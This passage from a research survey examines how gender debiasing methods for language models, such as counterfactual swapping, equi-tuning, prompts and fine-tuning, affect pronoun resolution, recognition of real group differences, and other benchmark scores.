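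Parihar and colleagues attribute the loss to unnatural gender-swapped copies of the text. The control experiment by Fatemi and colleagues suggests that further training on a small collection could cause part of it. Parihar and colleagues didn't compare their model with one trained on the same news text without swaps, and they didn't test coreference.

In *FairLangProc*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) compared eight debiasing methods on BERT in what they describe as a proof of concept. For gender swapping, they added the swapped text while training the model for each GLUE task. The average GLUE score barely changed, from 77.4 to 77.5. A measure of how strongly the model associates men with mathematics and women with the arts fell from 0.244 to 0.127 on average, though it rose in three of the nine tasks. On WNLI, the only pronoun task in GLUE, both scores were below chance, and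 swapping lowered the score from 38.0% to 36.6%, a difference of one question out of 71.

*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) tests simple gender swapping on a text classifier that doesn't have to resolve pronouns. Swapping reduced the accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 points to 0.7, with a small loss of overall accuracy.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated a short, early stretch of the training of OLMo 2, an open language model, using altered documents. Where a document mentioned a profession about which the model was biased, they changed every stereotypical pronoun to the other gender. They then tested coreference, and the gap in scores between pro- and anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences shrank in both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models.

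This is good evidence that pronouns in the training text cause some of the bias. Nadkarni and colleagues changed the pronouns in only one direction for each profession, so they didn't test symmetry. They also didn't check whether a pronoun referred to the profession or to someone else in the document, so they must have given some named people the wrong pronouns. WinoBias can't detect the harm this might do, because all its sentences can be resolved without the pronoun's gender.

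Replacing gendered words with neutral ones has a different effect from swapping them. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-2 models from a 2024 study by Bartl and Leavy, who had trained them further on text with neutral nouns and with "they" in place of "he" and "she". The models came to strongly prefer singular "they", even after gendered antecedents. Their choice of pronoun therefore depended little on whether the text was about a man or a woman, which is close to invariance. But masculine expressions were still the most probable after neutral antecedents, so the training weakened the effect of factual gender without removing the male default.

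### From encouraged symmetry to exact symmetry

None of these experiments makes a model exactly symmetric. About a third of the measured bias remained in the coreference systems of Lu and colleagues, and BERT still distinguished between men's and women's names after Webster and colleagues had trained it on swapped text. A partly symmetric model can keep some preference for "he" after "John" even if nothing in its training text supports it. EquiGPT2 can't keep any such preference, because names aren't on its list. The small losses in these studies therefore don't show that exact symmetry with an incomplete list would be safe.

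The comparison may be too favorable to training in another respect. A network that learns from swapped text can adjust its other weights to make up for what it loses, whereas equi-tuning averages the outputs of a finished model. In the SCAN experiment described earlier, further training recovered nearly all the accuracy lost through averaging. A system trained on swapped text could therefore do well on coreference even if an averaged model with the same list of pairs did badly.

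The results of Lu and colleagues count against the idea that symmetry and coreference conflict in general. Their training text was symmetric wherever no named person was involved, and accuracy didn't drop. This fits the earlier derivation, in which the harm comes from swapping a pronoun without the name or noun it refers to.

A direct test would train one coreference system on four versions of the same text, with names left alone, hidden, exempt or paired. It would then score only the pronouns that gender alone can resolve, such as "she" in "John phoned Mary because she was late". None of these studies reports a separate score for such pronouns.

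## Tests of current large language models on pronouns and real group differences

GPT-2 may have been too weak at coreference for debiasing to do it much harm. Debiasing could do more harm to newer models, because by 2023 large language models could use a name's gender to resolve a pronoun almost perfectly, at least in short sentences. Later tests show where models still confuse people's pronouns, and a separate group of tests contains questions for which treating two groups alike gives the wrong answer.

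### Stereotypes fill in what the text leaves out

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, wrote 15 sentences like "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked four models who was late. Each sentence had four versions, which varied the order of the occupations and the pronoun ("he" or "she"). The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". Always choosing the subject, or always choosing the person with less authority, would not explain this, because the answer would be the same for both pronouns. The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time.

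The researchers then added names, as in "John, the doctor, phoned Mary, the nurse, because she was late". Half of these 120 sentences went against the stereotype. The four models matched the pronoun to the name's gender 97% to 99% of the time.

This is close to the test that the equi-tuning papers lack. If one of these models were made exactly symmetric, with he/she listed as a pair but no names on the list, it should do no better than chance.

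Two later models behaved similarly when they rewrote texts. *ProText* (2026) reports that in April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed a person's gender in under 5% of cases where the original used a gendered pronoun. Mistakes were most common where the text used a title or a family word, such as "Mrs." or "husband". When the original had "they" or no pronoun, the models sometimes added "he" or "she", following stereotypes.

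In both studies, the models mostly used the gender stated in the text and relied on stereotypes when the text stated none. This is encouraging for debiasing, because a method could in principle reduce the stereotyping without affecting how the models use stated gender.

Whether the stereotypes are weakening depends partly on the measure. Kotek and colleagues cite a test by Kapoor and Narayanan in which GPT-3.5 got 34% of anti-stereotypical WinoBias questions wrong and 12% of pro-stereotypical ones. GPT-4 got 26% and 8% wrong, respectively. The gap shrank from 22 points to 18, but the ratio of the error rates grew from 2.8 to 3.2. WinoBias was probably in both models' training data.

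*Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities in Coreference Resolution* (2025) made WinoBias harder by adding descriptions of people's age, nationality, body type and other traits, producing 245,700 prompts. Across five models, confidence in the right answer differed between groups by as much as 40%, and it was lowest for people with two disadvantaged traits in anti-stereotypical sentences. But confidence also fell when the description named a privileged group. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had memorised sentences rather than worked out the answers, so the results reflect both unfairness between groups and a general sensitivity to changes in wording.

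### When the text mentions a second person

In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model keeps using the pronoun that a text has already given someone. One of their texts begins "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full", and a later sentence about the accountant has a blank where "her" belongs. In harder versions, up to five sentences about another person, who has a different pronoun, come between the two. To fill the blank correctly, the model has to keep track of which pronoun refers to whom.

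The researchers tested 37 versions of models with up to 70 billion parameters, which had to choose among "he", "she", "they" and "xe" or their other forms. The best model scored 95% when the text mentioned no second person. Adding a single sentence about someone else lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. People found the task trivial and scored 99.8%.

Even when the text mentioned only one person, models were significantly more accurate with "he" than with "she", and more accurate with "she" than with "they" or "xe". Debiasing that made a model worse at tracking whom "she" refers to would therefore worsen an existing weakness.

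Reasoning models might do better, since they write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) compared six open models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further on answers from its reasoning model R1. Of the 800,000 training examples, 600,000 dealt with mathematics, code or logic. The comparison used three coreference tests and three tests of pronoun use, including the one with the accountant.

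Accuracy rose on all six tests, by an average of 31% relative to the original models, enough to take a score of 40% to about 52%. Most models still did only slightly better than guessing.

Some of the improvement had little to do with pronouns. Five of the six original models had never learnt to follow instructions and often gave incomplete or ambiguous answers. Such answers almost disappeared after the extra training. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, already followed instructions. It improved less on coreference and got worse on two of the tests of pronoun use. Gautam read 116 answers that had become correct and judged the reasoning plausible in 78% of them, though some of that reasoning relied on gender stereotypes.

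These models date from 2024 and early 2025. None of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the 34-point drop may not apply to them. The drop does show that a high score on short sentences about one person is weak evidence of how well a model handles longer texts.

### How stated gender and stereotypes interact inside a model

Suppose a text uses "they" for a technician, then "she" for a customer, and then returns to the technician. The pronoun established for the technician is "they", the most recent pronoun is "she", and the stereotype for technicians is "he". Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for these influences inside open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families.

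They ran a model on two texts, copied part of an internal vector from one run into the other, and checked whether the predicted pronoun changed as expected. An algorithm learnt which part to copy. In all six models they examined this way, they found parts that carried the stated pronoun, the recent pronoun and the stereotype.

The parts for the stated pronoun and the stereotype overlapped, while the part for the recent pronoun was distinct. Veloso and Schütze reached a similar conclusion about factual and stereotypical gender with a different method. The overlap varies, though. In one comparison with Gemma 2 9B, copying the stereotype part changed the pronoun as expected 70% of the time, but copying the stated-pronoun part did so only 44% of the time.

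This overlap is a reason to expect damage from careless editing. If a model retrieves "they" for this technician through much the same mechanism that retrieves "he" for technicians in general, disabling that mechanism could affect both. 2DAMA's difficulty in separating the two signals is consistent with this. But Trinley and colleagues didn't debias anything, so they haven't tested the prediction.

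The tests showed that a model's handling of pronouns can depend heavily on a few attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. Switching off 11 selected heads in OLMo 2 1B cut accuracy on 50 sentences from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off 11 selected heads had little effect. The tendency to repeat the latest pronoun was spread over many heads in most models, but in Qwen 2.5 7B, switching off a single head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%.

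Trinley and colleagues also tried to predict each model's choice among "he", "she" and "they" from the three influences. Let *g*, *r* and *s* be the stated pronoun, the most recent one and the stereotypical one. Each candidate *a* gets the score

*w_G*·[*a* = *g*] + *w_R*(*r*)·[*a* = *r*] + *w_S*(*s*)·[*a* = *s*]

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The scores then determine the three probabilities. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, these predictions came within 0.915 to 0.995 of the models' behaviour. Leaving out the stated pronoun lowered the match by at most 0.024. Leaving out both other influences lowered it much more in some models, from 0.915 to 0.700 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

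They conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype. The comparison puts the stated pronoun at some disadvantage, because it has one adjustable weight while recency and stereotype have three each, one per pronoun. Those extra weights can account for a general preference for "he". The measure also separates the explanations poorly, since in Llama 3.1 8B each of the three influences alone gave a match of at least 0.93.

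### What a he/she swap does with "they" and neopronouns

Neopronouns are newer pronouns such as "xe" and "thon", which some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they". Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), in *MISGENDERED*, told models which pronouns a person uses and then asked them to fill in the missing pronoun in a sentence about that person. Accuracy averaged 75.9% for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. With 11 sets of pronouns to choose from, random guessing would score about 9%.

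The models also chose pronouns based on names, even when the prompt had just stated the person's pronouns. For people who use "he", accuracy was almost three times as high with a masculine name as with a feminine one. Adding up to 20 solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy on neopronouns to 64.7% at best. These models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and some larger ones did far better a year later. In tests by Gautam and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 got "xe" right 96% of the time when the text mentioned nobody else.

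A symmetry between "he" and "she" doesn't help with any of this. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.10, "she" 0.60 and "they" 0.05 after "The nurse said that". Exact equi-tuning makes "he" and "she" equally likely, at 0.35 each, but leaves "they" at 0.05 because "they" isn't in a pair.

The swap also does little harm to predictions of "they". In the text about the technician and the customer, it changes the customer from "she" to "he", but the right pronoun for the technician is "they" in both versions. If the model predicts "they" for both, the averaged prediction is also correct.

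Adding "they" to the swap is difficult because a list of words can't tell singular "they" from plural "they". If the swap turns "he" into "she", "she" into "they" and "they" into "he", all three must be equally likely after any context without gendered words. After "The doctors said that", a model might give "they" 0.70, "he" 0.02 and "she" 0.01, but the symmetric version gives each of them about 0.24.

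Neopronouns don't have that problem, and their forms can even be easier to pair. Hossain and colleagues list these:

| Subject | Object | Possessive before a noun | Possessive alone | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | him | his | his | himself |
| she | her | her | hers | herself |
| they | them | their | theirs | themself |
| xe | xem | xyr | xyrs | xemself |

"They" and "xe" each have five different forms, so their forms match one to one, unlike those of "he" and "she". The verbs still differ, since "they are" corresponds to "xe is".

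Symmetry could help people who use neopronouns. Suppose a text has already introduced someone's pronoun, and a model gives the right subject pronoun a probability of 0.90 if it is "he", 0.80 if it is "she" and 0.10 if it is "xe". A three-way swap would average these to 0.60 for each pronoun, a large gain for "xe". No wrong pronoun could then exceed 0.40, so the model would choose correctly for everyone.

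Many models split "xe" into two tokens, so exchanging single tokens isn't enough. Equi-tuning would also require "xe" to be as likely as "she" after "The nurse said that", which is very far from how people write. The equi-tuning experiments on gender covered only masculine and feminine words, so this possible benefit for "xe" is untested.

Other languages would need yet another kind of swap. *GRUFF* (2026) adapts the accountant test to German, with two sets of neopronouns. German articles and nouns also have to agree in gender, so changing only the pronoun would leave a sentence inconsistent.

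### Questions on which equal treatment is the wrong answer

In all the pronoun examples, the text gives the relevant gender. Other questions depend on real differences between groups. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not women, so a model that treats them alike on this question is wrong.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has mostly ignored such cases. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. Their suite has eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions the right answer picks out one group, and in the rest the right answer is that the groups are the same.

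Four of the benchmarks are factual and cover religious populations, the make-up of occupations, US discrimination law and grounds for asylum. One legal question is whether a shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion, so the shop could refuse only the cap. The other four benchmarks depend on values, with questions such as which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful, or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

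Wang and colleagues use two scores:

- **DiffAware** is the share of questions with a real difference on which the model picks the right group.
- **CtxtAware** takes the number of those correct answers and divides it by the same number plus the number of times the model picked a group when it should have treated them the same.

Tests between September and December 2024 covered ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o looked the fairest on two established benchmarks, with scores of at least 0.95 out of 1. On the new benchmarks, the same two models seldom scored above 0.75. Random guessing gives a score of one third on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. Models with better general knowledge tended to have higher CtxtAware scores, but they did not tend to have higher DiffAware scores.

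Wang and colleagues then added instructions meant to reduce bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, to the prompts of three larger models. DiffAware scores fell in nearly every case. Some models had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after being told to be fair, they answered that neither sex was. The main exception was asylum, where the researchers suspect that the instructions made models more willing to grant asylum to one group instead of denying it to both.

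DiffAware can fall because a model names a group less often, which lowers its accuracy on questions with a real difference but raises it on equal-treatment questions. Suppose a model picks the right group on 700 of 1,000 questions with a real difference, and wrongly picks a group on 300 of 1,000 equal-treatment questions. DiffAware and CtxtAware are then both 0.70. If an instruction turns half of all these choices into "the same", DiffAware halves to 0.35, CtxtAware stays at 0.70, and the number of correct answers on the equal-treatment questions rises from 700 to 850. The paper's main chart for the debiasing instructions shows only DiffAware.

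One of the instructions also stated that taking any protected characteristic into account was illegal. A model that follows this will get questions about lawful exceptions wrong, so those errors are at least partly due to the instruction. But the instruction doesn't excuse false statements about who works in which job.

Exact symmetry would also do badly on these questions. For example, swapping the gendered words in "Who does the US draft apply to, men or women?" only changes the order of the options, so the right answer is still "men". If the model gives "men" a probability of 0.96 for both versions, swapping the answers back for the second version turns that into 0.04, and the average is 0.50. As with the facts about Barack Obama, a complete list of pairs can't fix this, because the right answer doesn't change with the swap.

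Wang and colleagues left coreference out of their review, on the grounds that narrower systems often handle it. Their results show that instructions to treat groups alike can suppress real differences, but do not show whether such instructions make models worse at working out who "she" refers to.

### Do exceptions let stereotypes back in?

Wang and colleagues argue for recognising group differences not only for accuracy, but also because of harm and past discrimination. The same false assumption can do more damage to a group that already suffers from it, so they consider it worse to assume that a Muslim is a terrorist than to assume it of an atheist. They also argue that ignoring group membership hides past discrimination and makes present inequalities look natural. They cite medical research showing that models that ignore group differences can be worse at correcting racial disparities.

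The argument against allowing exceptions is that someone has to decide, for each one, that a difference is real and relevant, and people who hold stereotypes usually mistake them for real differences. A rule with no exceptions is also much easier to check, since a tester only has to swap the groups and compare the answers.

Relaxed equi-tuning has this problem, as the prompts about John and the doctor showed. Exempting "men" and "women" would fix the answer about the draft, but it would also keep whatever the model originally answered to "Who make better engineers, men or women?"

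Wang and colleagues' own experiments give the objection some support. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences improved DiffAware but worsened CtxtAware, meaning the models drew more distinctions where none were warranted. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single prompt could tell a model when a difference matters. They also accept that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and makes group differences seem fixed.

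The objection is strongest against the benchmarks that depend on values. One of them includes questions about whether more should be done to increase a group's representation in an occupation, and people who oppose affirmative action will reject the answer it scores as correct. Wang and colleagues accept this and suggest that users choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose. A low score on that benchmark may reflect a political disagreement rather than a factual error, such as a wrong answer about the draft.

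Coreference needs a much narrower exception than either. A model can link "she" to Mary using only the information in the sentence about her, without relying on generalisations about women. A rule that protected only gender stated in the text would leave little room for stereotypes to return, provided that the system could recognise stated gender reliably.

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019), Garg, Perot and colleagues faced a similar problem with classifiers that detect toxic comments. They noted that such a classifier might label "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless. Training it to score the two alike clearly improves it. But "That's so gay" is an insult, and "That's so straight" isn't. They call pairs like the second asymmetric counterfactuals, because the right label changes when the group does.

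Insults that exploit a stereotype occur mostly in toxic comments, so Garg and colleagues also tried a version that enforced equal scores only for comments that people had labelled non-toxic. This exempts whole comments rather than particular words, much as Demir and colleagues' "dependent" labels exempt whole prompts. Both approaches are limited by the need for people to label the text first.

### What debiasing costs newer models

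Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing methods to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The methods were a projection in one layer, the same projection in five layers, BiasEdit, which makes a small edit to the weights, and an instruction in the prompt. In each test, they targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and then measured all four kinds.

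They used StereoSet, which gives a sentence like "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible next sentences. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. Let *L* be the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant sentence to the irrelevant one, and *S* the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. The combined score is

*L* · min(*S*, 100 − *S*)/50

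so a model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72, and an ideal one scores 100.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores for the other three kinds of bias got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 checks. Chand and colleagues conclude that reducing one bias tends to increase others because a model's representations of groups are entangled.

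General damage to the models explains some of these results better than a trade of one bias for another. The profession score fell by an average of 3.16 points when the researchers targeted bias about professions, and by 3.20 when they targeted race. If they had been trading biases, targeting professions should at least have improved the profession score. The preference for relevant sentences also weakened in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more.

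The methods may also have been unusually crude. Chand and colleagues computed each bias direction from a model's final layer and then removed it from other layers, where the same direction may represent something else. Karvonen and Marks computed a separate direction for every layer, and their projection nearly eliminated gaps in hiring decisions. BiasEdit reduced the preference for stereotypes most often, in 72.5% of cases, but it was trained on the same StereoSet examples used to evaluate it. The religion figures are based on only 78 examples, so in a model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60, one changed answer can move the score by more than 2 points.

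Spillover can also be beneficial. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and two related models to reduce gender and racial bias, and they report that bias about nationality, religion and physical appearance also decreased. The two studies used different models, methods and tests, so whether spillover helps or harms probably depends on these details.

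Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, report something close to a free lunch. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, to notice a stereotype in its own reasoning and correct course. The training had three stages:

1. The model learnt from 10,000 questions with worked reasoning, both to answer them without bias and to repair a biased answer.
2. It learnt to prefer the repaired reasoning to the biased version. Only the steps after the stereotype appeared counted, so training didn't penalise the sound steps before it.
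3. It produced new training examples itself. The researchers forced it to begin with a stereotype, had it revise its answer several times, and kept the result if the answer settled down.

The table compares the original model, the original model prompted to correct itself, and the trained model without that prompt. The first six tests measure fairness, and the last two measure knowledge of science and skill at arithmetic problems.

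| Test | Qwen3-8B | With a prompt to self-correct | Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 95.2 | 91.0 | 97.0 |
| UnQover | 97.3 | 95.4 | 99.5 |
| CEB-Adult | 63.1 | 37.1 | 67.1 |
| CEB-Credit | 52.2 | 33.2 | 65.8 |
| CEB-Jigsaw | 72.4 | 20.6 | 72.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 68.8 | 68.8 | 71.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.7 | 81.7 | 93.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.2 | 84.4 | 87.6 |
| Average | 77.5 | 64.0 | 81.7 |

Fairness improved on five of the six tests and hardly changed on the sixth, and performance in science and arithmetic did not drop. The same training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 52.3 to 81.4.

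Removing stereotypes can't plausibly explain the 9.4-point gain on ARC's science questions, the second largest in the table. ARC and BBQ, which supplied the 10,000 training examples, both consist of multiple-choice questions. The model may have become better at answering questions in this format, with help from explanations written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Nearly all of the science gain came from the first stage. The BBQ score is weak evidence of general fairness because the model was trained on the same benchmark.

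The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Chand and colleagues tested quick fixes, which mostly did harm. Feng and colleagues also tested a quick fix, a prompt asking the model to check itself for bias. It lowered Qwen3-8B's average by 13.5 points and the averages of three other models by 6.5 to 9.5 points. Wang and colleagues also got worse answers from debiasing prompts. Feng and colleagues avoided the damage by training the model on thousands of examples, so the evidence is much stronger against quick fixes than against debiasing in general.

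The two studies also measured different things. Chand and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences, which can reveal small changes that may never affect an answer. Feng and colleagues counted correct answers, which can miss such changes. Chand and colleagues looked for side effects on other groups, while Feng and colleagues looked for them in science and arithmetic, where a person's gender rarely matters.

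Neither study tests coreference. In StereoSet, the next sentence may begin with "He", but the text mentions only one person, so there is nothing to resolve. BBQ comes a little closer because its questions describe two people and ask which one did something. But in the version that Wang and colleagues quote, both people are men, and the clue is a briefcase or a wheelchair. Self-Debias could have become worse at linking "she" to Mary, or at recognising that the draft applies only to men, without lowering its reported scores. The risk to recognising real group differences seems more serious, since its training rewards neutral answers whenever a stereotype might be involved.

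Some newer methods aim explicitly for invariance, which makes the missing test more important. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* defines its goal as output probabilities that stay approximately the same when only the group in the prompt changes. Lan and colleagues train a model on prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and minimise

(1/*n*) Σᵢ KL(*pᵢ* ‖ *p̄*)

where *pᵢ* contains the predictions for the *i*-th of *n* prompts, *p̄* is their average, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is zero only if all the predictions are identical. That is reasonable when the next word is an occupation, as in Lan and colleagues' prompt about a young woman who is often in a hospital, but with pronouns it would erase factual gender. Both papers report that general performance held up, but general performance is a poor guide to pronouns, as perplexity was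 for GPT-2.

Unmodified models got at least 97% of Kotek and colleagues' sentences with names right in 2023. Testing a model on these sentences before and after debiasing would therefore be a quick and easy way to check whether the method had damaged the model's ability to link a pronoun to a name.
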